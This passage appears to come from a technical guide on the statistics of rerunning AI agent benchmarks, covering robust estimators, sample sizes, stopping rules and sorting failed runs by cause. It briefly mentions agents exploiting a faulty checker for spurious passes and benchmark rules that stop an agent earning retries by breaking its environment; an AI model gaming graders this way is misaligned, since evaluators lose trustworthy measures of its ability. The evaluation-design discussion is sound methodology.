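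For ten runs, the theorems mainly establish that the estimators have the right structure. Finding the size of the error requires direct calculation, which is possible when failures only lower scores.

### When failures only lower the score

A crashed run almost always scores less than it would have. Suppose a share ε of the runs falls far below all the sound ones. Half of all scores lie below the median, and these include all the failures, so the share of sound runs below it is only

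(0.5 − ε) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1 this is 44.4%, and for normal scores the median converges to 0.14σ below μ. With ε = 0.2 it is 37.5%, and the median converges to 0.32σ below μ. If σ = 1.5 points, these shifts are 0.21 and 0.48 points. They are the same whether a failed run loses 30 points or 60.

The plain mean shifts by ε times the number of points a failed run loses. If a failed run loses 30 points, the mean shifts by 3 points at ε = 0.1 and 6 points at ε = 0.2, more than ten times the median's shift in both cases.

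More reruns stop helping much once chance error has fallen to the size of this fixed shift. In large samples, the standard error of the median is 0.5/√n divided by the density of the scores at the median. Because only a share 1 − ε of the runs is sound, the density is slightly lower than without failures, and the standard error comes to 1.41σ/√n at ε = 0.1 and 1.65σ/√n at ε = 0.2. It equals the shift when

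- n = (1.41/0.14)², about 100 runs, for ε = 0.1
- n = (1.65/0.32)², about 27 runs, for ε = 0.2

For small ε, the shift and the standard error share the factor 1.25σ, so the crossover is at roughly 1/ε² runs, or about 400 at ε = 0.05. Past the crossover, returns diminish quickly. The typical total error is the square root of the squared shift plus the squared standard error. With ε = 0.1, it falls from 0.30 points at 100 runs to 0.23 at 400, and more runs can't reduce it below 0.21.

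Few evaluators come near these numbers. With ten runs and ε = 0.1, the median's standard error is about 0.67 points, three times its shift, so more reruns are still worthwhile. The plain mean's shift already equals its standard error at about nine runs for ε = 0.1 and about four for ε = 0.2.

These figures apply when fewer than half of the runs fail. With ten runs and ε = 0.2, there is a 3.3% chance that five or more fail, and the median can then be off by many points.

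### Trimming only the low scores

If failures can only lower a score, dropping equally many high and low scores seems wasteful. In the invented example, dropping only the two lowest runs gives a mean of 60.25, exactly the mean of the sound runs. But the evaluator must choose how many runs to drop. The table shows the average error for ten runs when each failed run scores 30 points below μ and sound scores are normally distributed with σ = 1.5 points.

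| Runs that failed | Plain mean | Median | 20% trimmed mean | Mean without the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.48 |
| 1 | −3.0 | −0.21 | −0.23 | +0.28 |
| 2 | −6.0 | −0.47 | −0.57 | 0 |
| 3 | −9.0 | −0.83 | −5.5 | −3.75 |

Dropping the two lowest runs is ideal when exactly two failed. When none failed, it discards two valid low runs and overstates the model's capability by half a point. When three failed, it is off by almost four points. The median has or ties for the smallest average error in every row except the one with two failures, and its error stays below one point in every row.

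With the shorth mean, which Niss and Tewari also analyse, the scores determine which side is trimmed. It averages the scores in the shortest interval that contains a set share of them. For the ten example scores and a share of 80%, that interval runs from 58.4 to 62.2 and the result is again 60.25. When no run has failed and the scores are symmetrically distributed, the interval is as likely to leave out high scores as low ones, so the estimate is right on average. Niss and Tewari suggest it for contamination that is mostly on one side, although its worst-case bound is looser than the trimmed mean's.

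### What knowing the direction buys

The two models at 60.00 and 60.42 were indistinguishable only because the first model's bad runs could score high. If bad runs can only score low, that explanation is ruled out and the floor can fall. Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues (2018) work out by how much in *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection*. Their motivating example is a network of pollution sensors, where local sources raise some readings above the city's background level. Failed runs lower scores instead of raising them, so the paper's results apply with the signs reversed.

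Their estimator uses the end of the list that failures disturb least. For failed runs, that means taking the q-th highest score and subtracting the amount by which the q-th highest of n normal scores should exceed the centre. Low failures do not change which sound score is q-th highest. They only reduce the number of sound scores it came from, and near the top that makes little difference. With 1,000 runs and ε = 0.1, the choice of q has these effects:

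| Score used | Shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Median | −0.14σ | 0.04σ |
| 100th highest, corrected | −0.06σ | 0.06σ |
| 10th highest, corrected | −0.04σ | 0.12σ |

A quantile nearer the top is shifted less by failures but varies more by chance, so the best choice lies in between. Carpentier and colleagues prove that with a suitable q the error is of order εσ/√log(ε²n), once the number of bad runs is well above √n. Unlike the ordinary floor, this error goes to zero as n grows, but extremely slowly. At ε = 0.1, going from 1,000 runs to a million only halves it. The method also works when more than half the runs have failed, which no estimator can do without knowing which way failures move the scores. Neither the number of failures nor σ has to be known in advance, because choosing q from the data and estimating σ from the gap between two quantiles achieves the same rate.

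None of this helps an evaluator with ten runs. The rule that Carpentier and colleagues give for q selects the median when there are fewer than 4√n bad runs. With ten runs, 4√n is 12.6, so the rule always selects the median. With larger samples, the method relies on the highest scores, which would be corrupted by a few runs in which the model exploited a faulty checker. An evaluator should therefore rule out spurious passes before assuming that all errors lower scores.

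### Intervals when the failure rate is unknown

The median does not depend on ε, but any estimate of its error does. Turning Luo and Gao's limit into a 95% confidence interval requires a value for ε, and run scores alone cannot provide that value because bad scores may look like anything, including sound scores.

Luo and Gao work out how long an interval must be to stay valid for any ε up to 5%. Even if no run has failed, its length cannot shrink faster than σ/√log n. At that rate, going from 100 runs to 10,000 shortens the interval by 29%, whereas an ordinary interval would become ten times shorter. Cho and colleagues find the same slow rate for binomial counts, which are closer to run scores. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) extends the analysis to several quantities at once.

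*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes a milder form of contamination, in which bad values are shifted but have the same random noise as good ones. Even under this assumption, if σ is also unknown, no interval that allows for every ε can shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving its length takes at least 256 times as many runs.

An evaluator can avoid this penalty by using information other than the scores to set an upper limit on ε. For example, if the evaluator can tell from the logs that at most one of ten runs was disrupted, the median's average shift is at most about 0.2 points by the calculations above, and the evaluator can add that amount to the ordinary interval.

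## How many reruns make the estimate stable

Even with a limit on how many runs could have failed, the number of runs an evaluator needs depends on what "stable" means. An estimate can be stable because its confidence interval is narrow, because it is precise enough to separate two models, or because a few crashed runs cannot distort it. Each meaning has its own formula for the number of runs, and an evaluator who wants all three needs the largest of the three numbers.

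### Formulas for the three meanings

Let σ be the standard deviation of sound run scores, in points. A 95% interval of ±w points around the mean needs

n = (1.96σ / w)²

runs. Detecting a difference of Δ points between two models needs

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)σ / Δ)²

runs of each model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. The factor of 2 is there because both averages vary.

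Protection against b bad runs depends on the estimator. The median needs 2b + 1 runs, and the interquartile mean (IQM) needs 4b. An evaluator rarely knows b beforehand, but may know roughly how often runs fail. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the chance that more than b of n runs fail is

Σ C(n, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from b + 1 to n

The formulas for width and difference require a value for σ, and the best source is a measurement on a similar agent and benchmark.

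### Measured variation between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three openly available models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve setups ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation of the run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across setups, with a median of about 1.5. The gap between a setup's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

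The standard deviation seems to depend on the harness. It was at least 1.4 points in all six setups with the harness R2E-Gym, and 1.2 or less in five of the six with a simpler harness, nano-agent. Using temperature zero instead of the recommended temperature raised the standard deviation in four of the six pairs and left it unchanged in the other two. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. When the estimate is 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the true value is 1.0 to 2.7.

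The sample-size formulas also assume that run scores are normally distributed. Eleven of the twelve setups passed a normality test. One failure is not surprising, since there is a 46% chance of at least one even if all the scores are normal. In the setup that failed, the ten runs averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0. The lowest run scored 28.8%, passing 13 fewer tasks than average, and accounts for about three quarters of the measured variance. Its low score could be due to bad luck or a short outage, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

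From the smallest, median and largest standard deviations, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent an evaluator needs:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 1.5, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, or 9,000 attempts in total. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each, or 36,000 attempts. A 95% chance of detecting a 2-point difference takes 15 runs of each agent instead of 9. The formula is for a known σ, and estimating σ from the same runs adds about one run per agent.

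Many published comparisons use one run of each agent. With σ = 1.5, the scores of two equally good agents will differ by 2 points or more in about a third of such comparisons.

These standard deviations may not apply to much stronger models and would need checking first. If attempts are independent, σ is at most √(p(1 − p)/500), where p is the pass rate. This limit falls from 2.2 points at p = 60% to 1.0 at 95%, so scores near 100% need fewer reruns.

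### The width of the interval

With σ = 1.5, an interval of ±1 point needs (1.96 × 1.5)² = 8.6 runs, which rounds up to 9. If the evaluator has to estimate σ from the same runs, Student's t distribution replaces the 1.96. If that estimate is also 1.5, eleven runs give ±1.01 and twelve give ±0.95, so the evaluator needs 12. Halving the width quadruples the number of runs needed, so ±0.5 takes 35 by the normal formula.

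Dividing 8.6 by each robust estimator's efficiency gives 10 runs for Huber's estimator, 11 for the IQM and 14 for the median. When no run has gone wrong, the median needs five more runs than the mean.

Benchmarks with few tasks need many more runs. The mathematics contest AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so σ can be as high as 9 points, and an average of five runs can have a standard error of 4. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a small reasoning model from Microsoft, used 50 runs on AIME 2025 and noted that this variation helps explain why evaluators who each averaged five runs had published different scores. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran AIME 2025 ten times as of fall 2025 and MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, once. The single MMLU-Pro run is still more precise, with a standard error from chance of at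 most 0.5 points, compared with up to 2.9 for the average of the ten AIME runs.

### The chance that too many runs fail

If each run fails with probability 0.1, the median of three runs fails when two or three of them do, which has probability 0.028. The table gives the same probability for other numbers of runs. The IQM here drops the lowest n/4 and the highest n/4 runs, with n/4 rounded down.

| Runs | Mean | IQM | Median |
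|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 52.2% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 1.1% | under 0.1% |

An extra run can make the estimate less robust to failed runs. A median of four runs tolerates only one failure, the same as a median of three, but has one more run that can fail. Evaluators who use the median should do an odd number of runs. For the IQM, the number of runs should be a multiple of four. Seven runs are much worse than four because the software still drops only the highest and lowest runs.

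Five runs are enough to keep the median's risk below 1% at this failure rate. If runs fail 20% of the time, it takes 13. Both figures assume that runs fail independently, so they are too optimistic for runs launched together. They also cover only the risk of getting more bad runs than the median can withstand. With fewer bad runs, the estimate still has the small fixed shift described in the previous section.

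With σ = 1.5, a median needs 14 runs to reach ±1 point, which gives far more protection against outlying runs than most evaluators need. On a steadier benchmark with σ = 0.7, three runs would reach ±1 point by the normal formula, and the reason to make five would be to protect against outlying runs.

### Variation between tasks and within tasks

So far σ has described how scores vary on one fixed set of tasks. For a claim about the wider population of similar tasks, Milletarì and Kundu derive the standard error by splitting the variance into two parts. In slightly changed notation, with N tasks and n runs,

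SE² = (B + W/n) / N

B, the between-task variance, measures how much the passing probabilities pᵢ differ from task to task. W, the within-task variance, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and measures how much results vary when the model repeats a task. Each run contains fresh attempts, so averaging over n runs divides W by n. But the runs all use the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection affects every run equally, and averaging doesn't reduce B.

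For pass/fail tasks, the within-task variance W and the between-task variance B add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average passing probability. An evaluator can calculate both from the number of tasks, the mean score and σ, the standard deviation across reruns. Two of the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on 500 tasks averaged about 35% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For these, W + B = 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 and W = 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125, so B = 0.115.

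| Runs of 500 tasks | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.5 |

Rerunning the same 500 tasks, however many times, cannot bring the standard error for the wider population of tasks below 1.5 points. Attempting 1,000 different tasks once each would reach 1.5 points with the same number of attempts as running the 500 tasks twice.

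Reruns help even less on other benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs each. Unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for the wider population by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most variable answers, compared with 29% in the example above. The reduction is small because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, which left little within-task variation to average out. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and warn that the limit may be different at the higher temperatures many evaluators use.

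If the evaluator can add tasks, the best number of attempts per task depends on prices. Zhou and colleagues give it as

√( (W/B) × (cost of a new task / cost of one attempt) )

In the example, W/B is close to 1, so if writing and checking a new task costs as much as 25 attempts, about five attempts per task is best. If new tasks are free, it is best to make one attempt per task and spend the budget on more tasks. The interval's width changes little near the optimum. On one benchmark, making five attempts per task when 16 would be ideal widens the interval by only 1.3%.

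A common mistake is to pool all the attempts and treat them as independent. Five runs of 500 tasks are 2,500 attempts, and the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of √(0.2275/2,500), or 0.95 points. This is too large for the fixed benchmark, where the standard error is 0.7, and too small for the wider population of tasks, where it is 1.7. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* describes an extreme case in which every rerun gives the same answers. The reruns then add no information, but with enough of them the pooled significance test can make a small difference between two models look almost certain.

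For estimates about the wider population of tasks, *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), by engineers at the job site Indeed, recommends a bootstrap that draws whole tasks at random and keeps all the attempts at each drawn task together. In simulations with 200 tasks and five attempts per task, its 95% intervals contained the true value 95.2% of the time. Also redrawing the attempts within each task made the intervals about 30% wider than necessary, because it counted the within-task variation twice. The difference was this large because the simulated tasks varied little in difficulty. When tasks vary a lot, the two methods give nearly the same intervals.

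### Choosing between the fixed benchmark and the wider population

True capability covers only the benchmark's own tasks, so the standard error of its estimate is σ/√n. True capability is the right target for reproducing a published score or checking whether an update changed an agent's performance on a given test. It is also the right target when the tasks are themselves the goal. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and specific important problems such as P versus NP.

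For a claim about coding ability in general, the standard error formula assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of a wider population, which is true of few benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems, and other benchmark authors pick tasks that are difficult or easy to check. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The calculated standard error is therefore best read as a minimum.

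Reruns help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. If both models attempt the same tasks, a hard selection of tasks lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. B is reduced to the variance across tasks of the gap pᵢ(first model) − pᵢ(second model). The within-task variance doesn't cancel, because the two models' attempts vary independently.

Wang measured the within-task and between-task parts of the standard error for many pairs of models and found that the within-task part is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the between-task standard error of a difference was typically less than half the within-task one. For two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth, so averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run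 value. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an evaluator who makes one attempt per problem and ignores the pairing can distinguish two models scoring around 50% only if they differ by about 12 points. Pairing and averaging reduce the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

Zhou and colleagues found that reruns helped very little, but they were measuring the uncertainty of a single model's score, which includes all the variation in difficulty between tasks. The value of reruns also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, Wang found that most of the variation came from within tasks at temperature 0.8 and from differences between tasks at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

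To estimate B from five attempts per task, the evaluator has to subtract W/5 from the observed variance of the task pass rates, because chance variation adds that much. In the example, the observed variance would be about 0.1375, and the subtraction brings it down to 0.115. This correction is essential when comparing similar models, because the remaining B is so small. With five attempts per problem on MATH500, the uncorrected estimates were off by about 70%, and adding more problems did not help.

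### How a few reruns mislead

Reruns can also measure how stable an agent is, but a handful of them gives a poor estimate. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They ran each task five times and counted it as unstable if its scores did not all fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail). In one campaign, 25% of 87 tasks were unstable. In another, with the same configuration and 50 of the same tasks, 23 (46%) were unstable, compared with the roughly 13 they would have expected from the first campaign.

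A gap of that size is near the limit of what chance plausibly produces, so conditions may have changed between the campaigns. But chance could still explain much of it, because five runs often fail to reveal that a task's results vary. A task that an agent passes 90% of the time looks perfectly stable in 59% of five-run campaigns, because all five results are identical.

Some tasks also vary much more than others. In the campaign with 87 tasks, the median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the unstable tasks had a standard deviation of 0.350. An evaluator who checks repeatability on a few tasks may therefore pick only steady ones and conclude that the whole benchmark is steady. Of the 24 tasks that the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. Sediqin and colleagues also found instability on Terminal-Bench, where between 27% and 42%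 of tasks switched between pass and fail across five runs of the five agents they examined.

Other evidence suggests that the simplest statistical model, the binomial, understates the uncertainty. It treats repeated attempts at a task as independent, with the same probability of success each time. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek predict that probability from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Results on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, varied considerably more than this model allows, and adding a parameter for extra variation markedly improved the fit. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find known security flaws, reports the same for its repeated passes.

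The extra variation may arise because an agent is better at some tasks than its overall ability predicts. Its attempts can still be independent in that case, and σ is unaffected. Alternatively, something such as a slow server may shift all the attempts in a run together. A shared shift with a standard deviation of 1 point would raise σ from 1.5 to 1.8, and adding tasks would not reduce the shift.

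An evaluator can tell these apart by comparing two estimates of σ. The first is the standard deviation of the run scores. The second is √(W/N), with W calculated from the results on each task, and it assumes that attempts are independent. If the first is much larger than the second, something is affecting whole runs. In the invented example with two outages, the ten scores have a standard deviation of 15.6 points, while independent attempts could produce at most 2.2.

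In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems in two languages and with two kinds of prompt, three times each. In 10 of 12 cases, the ranking from a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three. This is good evidence against relying on a single run, but it doesn't show that three runs are enough, because the study used the three-run ranking as its reference. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also report that the standard error fell by only 5% from one run to three. That figure is hard to interpret, because they describe the standard error as shrinking roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which would be a fall of 42%.

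### More attempts for unstable tasks

If most of the variation comes from a minority of tasks, it is natural to spend most of the attempts on them. For a fixed benchmark, the standard error of the average pass rate is

SE = (1/N) × √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/mᵢ )

where mᵢ is the number of attempts at task i. For a given total, the standard error is smallest when mᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). A task with a 50% passing probability should get five attempts for every three at a task with a 90% probability. The evaluator must then calculate each task's pass rate separately and average the rates with equal weight. Pooling the attempts would give the unstable tasks too much influence.

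Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks in a 500-task evaluation, and always gets the same result on each of the other 400. Five full runs take 2,500 attempts and give a standard error of 0.45 points. An evaluator who already knew which tasks were unstable could instead attempt each of those 21 times and the others once. That would also take 2,500 attempts, but the standard error would be 0.22 points. It would take about 21 full runs to match that.

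The gain mostly disappears when the evaluator has to find the unstable tasks first. Two pilot runs would miss half of them, because two attempts at a 50% task agree half the time. Accepting the pilot result wherever the two attempts agree, and scoring the other tasks on new attempts, also biases the estimate. A task with passing probability p then gets an expected score of p² + 2p(1 − p) × p, or 3p² − 2p³, instead of p. A majority vote over three attempts gives the same expected score.

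The evaluator can avoid the bias by using the pilot only to decide how many attempts each task gets, then calculating the score from new attempts at every task. In the example, that leaves 1,500 attempts for the estimate. However the evaluator divides them, the standard error is at least about 0.5 points, slightly larger than with five plain runs.

Extra attempts for unstable tasks are worth running mainly when an earlier evaluation of the same agent, or a very similar one, has already identified those tasks. They also make robust estimation harder, because most of the attempts no longer belong to complete runs. The evaluator then has no run scores to take a median of and has to find external failures in some other way.

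### When to stop

An average that has stopped moving can still be inaccurate, because each new run tends to move it less whether or not it is accurate. Many evaluators nonetheless stop rerunning at that point. At σ = 1.5 points, the fifth run typically changes the average by σ/√20, or 0.34 points, but the average of five runs is typically off by twice as much, 0.67 points.

A more formal rule, recommended in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024), is to add repeats until the prediction interval is narrower than a threshold, perhaps one point. A prediction interval covers the average that another evaluator would get from the same number of runs, so it is √2 times as wide as a confidence interval. With temperature zero and a fixed seed, the 2024 models tested in the paper rarely needed more than three repeats of short questions about compass directions.

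Such a rule is unreliable because it depends on an estimate of σ from very few runs. With five runs, the true σ can be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, at 95% confidence. The rule tends to stop when the estimate is too low, which also makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the true σ is 1.5 points, and an evaluator starts with three runs and stops as soon as the 95% confidence interval is within ±1 point. About 7% of evaluations stop after those three runs because the scores happen to lie close together. In those evaluations, the "95%" interval contains the true value only about 54% of the time.

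The simplest sound alternative is to fix the number of runs in advance, using a value of σ from an earlier evaluation or a cheaper model. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for variation in prompt wording. It called an evaluation reliable if the probability of an error above 1 point was below 10%, and used 100 rewordings on a reference model to find how many were enough. The number of rewordings a small Llama model needed was a safe upper limit for a larger one. It is uncertain whether that would hold for plain reruns of agents, given how much σ differed between harnesses in the data from Bjarnason and colleagues.

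An evaluator can also estimate σ from two pilot runs by comparing their results task by task instead of comparing the run scores. Wang notes that the variance of a few run scores is an inefficient estimate because it ignores the results on individual tasks. With two runs, W is half the share of tasks whose result changed. If 112 of 500 tasks changed, W is 0.112 and σ is √(0.112/500), or 1.5 points. This estimate is typically within about 4% of the true value if attempts are independent, whereas two run scores alone provide almost no information about σ.

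Stein's two-stage rule, which the statistician Charles Stein published in 1945, needs no outside value. The evaluator makes a first batch of n₀ runs, calculates their standard deviation s, and sets the total number of runs to

(t × s / w)², rounded up, and at least n₀

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. The evaluator then makes the remaining runs and reports the mean of all of them, ±w. If run scores are normal, this interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever σ is. It works because the evaluator calculates s only once, so later scores cannot affect the decision to stop, and because the mean of normal data is independent of their standard deviation.

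If s is 1.5 and the target is ±1 point, a first batch of five runs gives t = 2.78 and a total of 18 runs. With a first batch of ten, t is 2.26 and the total is 12. A crashed run in the first batch can make the total far too large. The ten scores with two outages would require more than 1,200 runs, so an evaluator should remove external failures before calculating s.

Confidence sequences suit evaluators who want to look at the results after every run. They are intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value at once, so the evaluator may stop at any time and for any reason. The idea goes back to work by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in the 1960s. For normal scores with a known σ, one version extends on either side of the mean by

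σ × √( (n + c) × log((n + c) / (0.0025c)) ) / n

Here 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, and c is a constant that the evaluator chooses before the first run. With c = 2 and σ = 1.5, the interval is ±2.1 points after five runs, ±1.45 after ten and ±1 after 21. A plan fixed in advance needs only nine runs for the same ±1 width, so being free to stop at any time more than doubles the number of runs.

If σ is unknown, the evaluator can put an upper limit on σ into the same formula, which remains valid. A score averaged over 500 independent attempts has a σ of at most 2.24 points, and with that limit, reaching ±1 point takes 48 runs. A confidence sequence is more practical for stopping early when two models' scores are far apart. Neither a confidence sequence nor Stein's rule protects against faults that every rerun shares. Both apply to the mean, so an evaluator who plans to report a median of run scores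 should fix the number of runs in advance.

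## Sorting failures by cause and rerunning them

Rules for choosing the number of runs assume that the scores are valid. To make them valid, evaluators can use the exit codes, error logs and usage counters that the harness saved to label each failure as external or the model's own, and then exclude or rerun the external ones. Flagging a run by its score doesn't show why it failed.

In the invented example, outages ruined 545 of the 5,000 attempts. An evaluator who finds those attempts in the logs can rerun just them, about a tenth of the original work, and end up with ten sound runs instead of eight. Sorting failures by cause also deals with scattered failures, which robust estimates of run scores can't remove. However, wrong labels bias the score, and excluding or rerunning attempts can bias it even when the labels are correct.

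### Finding the cause in the records

An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, normally 0 if it finished without an error. On its own, a 0 is weak evidence that an evaluation worked, because a harness can finish normally without recording any results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an order of checks for a failed or implausible run. The evaluator first confirms that the results file has the expected contents and that the model produced a real answer, since a server can respond to status queries while unable to generate text. The evaluator next checks GPU memory, the storage each container can access, and software versions, then reads the raw answers and the grader's output before attributing the failure to the model.

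Sediqin and colleagues sort failures by how the attempt ended, the text of its transcript and its usage counters. Their signs of an external failure include exhausted credit, a dead sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent works) and zero tool calls. Zero tool calls can be ambiguous, because a model can also give up without trying. The failure may be the model's own if the counters show that it generated text, but if they show no output, the request probably never reached the model.

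Token counts also help explain why an answer was cut off. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short before they reached the length limit, and that models occasionally repeated the same text until they hit it. A cut-off answer well below the requested limit therefore suggests a problem with the host, while one that repeats text until it reaches the limit suggests a problem with the model. Some hosts enforced lower limits than they advertised, so the evaluator should compare the token count with the limit in the request.

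An evaluator who reads only the agent's transcript can be misled. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by agents, describes a harness that gave the agent an empty result when a tool call failed. The transcript would show the agent acting strangely on empty data, while the harness's own files contained the error.

### From crashed containers to missing grades

A failure within the stated time and memory limits is the model's own, but it takes some investigation to tell whether a run failed that way.

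*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reruns an attempt only if the container crashes before the agent's first action, because the agent can't have caused such a crash. Its agents repair servers and storage clusters with full administrator rights, so they can easily disable the machines they are working on. Once the agent has started, every attempt counts, and the grader runs even after a timeout or an abnormal exit. If the environment is too damaged for the grader to run, the attempt scores zero, so an agent can't earn a retry by breaking its environment. The drawback is that a hardware fault or an API outage halfway through also counts against the agent.

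The order of events within an attempt can also help identify the cause of a failure. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a second program played the user. An audit of all 1,910 exchanges with this simulated user found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. The study excludes results that those errors affected, but still counts anything the agent did before an error, because the error can't have caused it.

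**API errors** caused by rate limits, dropped connections or expired keys are external to the agent. But when a request exceeds the model's maximum input length, the agent has let its working text grow too long, and *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the error as the agent's failure. In that benchmark, agents try to speed up 32 scientific programs and are scored on the share of running time they save.

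Some API interruptions are hard to classify. Anthropic's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 attempts because it flagged them as related to cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues count these as failures, which gives a score of 59.4%. On the other 29 tasks, the model scores 65.6%. Anthropic's own coding tool would have passed the flagged requests to an older Claude model, but the evaluators' setup prevented this. The lower score is more relevant to someone who would use the model through that setup, and the higher one to someone who wants to know what the model can do when its requests aren't blocked.

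**A timeout.** When an agent reaches its stated time limit, the evaluator should still grade the work it left. In the Terminal-Bench data of Buchanan and colleagues, 11.8% of the timed-out attempts they graded passed. A timeout is external if a server fault used up the agent's time, so the harness should record how long the agent waited for each response. This affects many attempts, because more than half of the failures on the repaired benchmark were timeouts, with shares ranging from 18% with one harness to 68% with another.

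Liu and colleagues treat **running out of memory** as the agent's failure, since each task has a fixed memory limit and choosing a program that fits within it is part of the job. They recognise it by exit code 137, which on Linux usually means the system forcibly killed the process. A cancelled job can leave the same code, so the evaluator should also check whether the container's record shows that it reached its memory limit. If another program on the machine used up the memory, the failure is external.

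If a grader result is missing but the agent finished and the harness saved its work, the evaluator can rerun the grader alone. This keeps the original attempt and uses much less compute than a new one. But the grader may be unreliable. Liu and colleagues graded 173 finished programs twice more, and ten passed one regrade and failed the other. Regrading only the failures would turn some of them into passes without giving borderline passes a chance to fail. If a task's grader can't score any program, as happened with three of their candidate tasks, the evaluator should remove the task for every model.

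### The rules of recent benchmarks

Benchmarks differ most in how they treat timeouts and runs that end without explanation. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of how well models interpret recordings of brain activity, reruns API and container failures but keeps invalid code and exhausted budgets as results. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents on personal computers, also reruns tasks that end in an empty answer, an answer it can't parse, or a hard timeout. *Async-RBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle asynchronous tasks, allows a rerun only when a documented infrastructure fault prevents scoring.

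| Source | Excluded or rerun | Scored as the agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | Every ending not listed in the next column | Passes, completed wrong answers, agent timeouts |
| Liu and colleagues | API failures, cancelled jobs, infrastructure errors, missing grader results | Wrong output, timeouts, running out of memory |
| Gao and colleagues | Failures before the agent starts | Everything after that, with 0 if the grader can't run |
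| *BrainBench* | API and container failures | Invalid code, timeouts, exhausted budgets |
| *HippoCamp* | Empty or unreadable answers, tool failures, hard timeouts | Completed wrong answers |
| *Async-RBench* | Documented infrastructure faults | Everything else |

*HippoCamp*'s rule is the most lenient toward the agent. A model that often returns nothing or times out gets another try, so the score partly measures how well it performs when it answers.

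Buchanan and colleagues use a filter that removes about 27% of attempts. It keeps unexplained crashes from lowering the model's score, but this also excludes unexplained crashes that the model caused. *Async-RBench* does the opposite by default, scoring an attempt unless there is evidence of a fault. The choice has a large effect, since a model that passes 60% of the remaining attempts would score only 44% if the removed 27% counted as failures.

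Liu and colleagues account for every attempt. In the first version of their benchmark, eight agents made three scored attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 768 in total. To get them, the evaluators needed 1,195 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| API failure after all retries | 215 |
| Cancelled by the infrastructure | 108 |
| Infrastructure error while running | 18 |
| Unexplained error | 4 |
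| Grader result missing or faulty | 4 |
| Valid but surplus | 65 |
| Replaced by a continuation of the same session | 13 |

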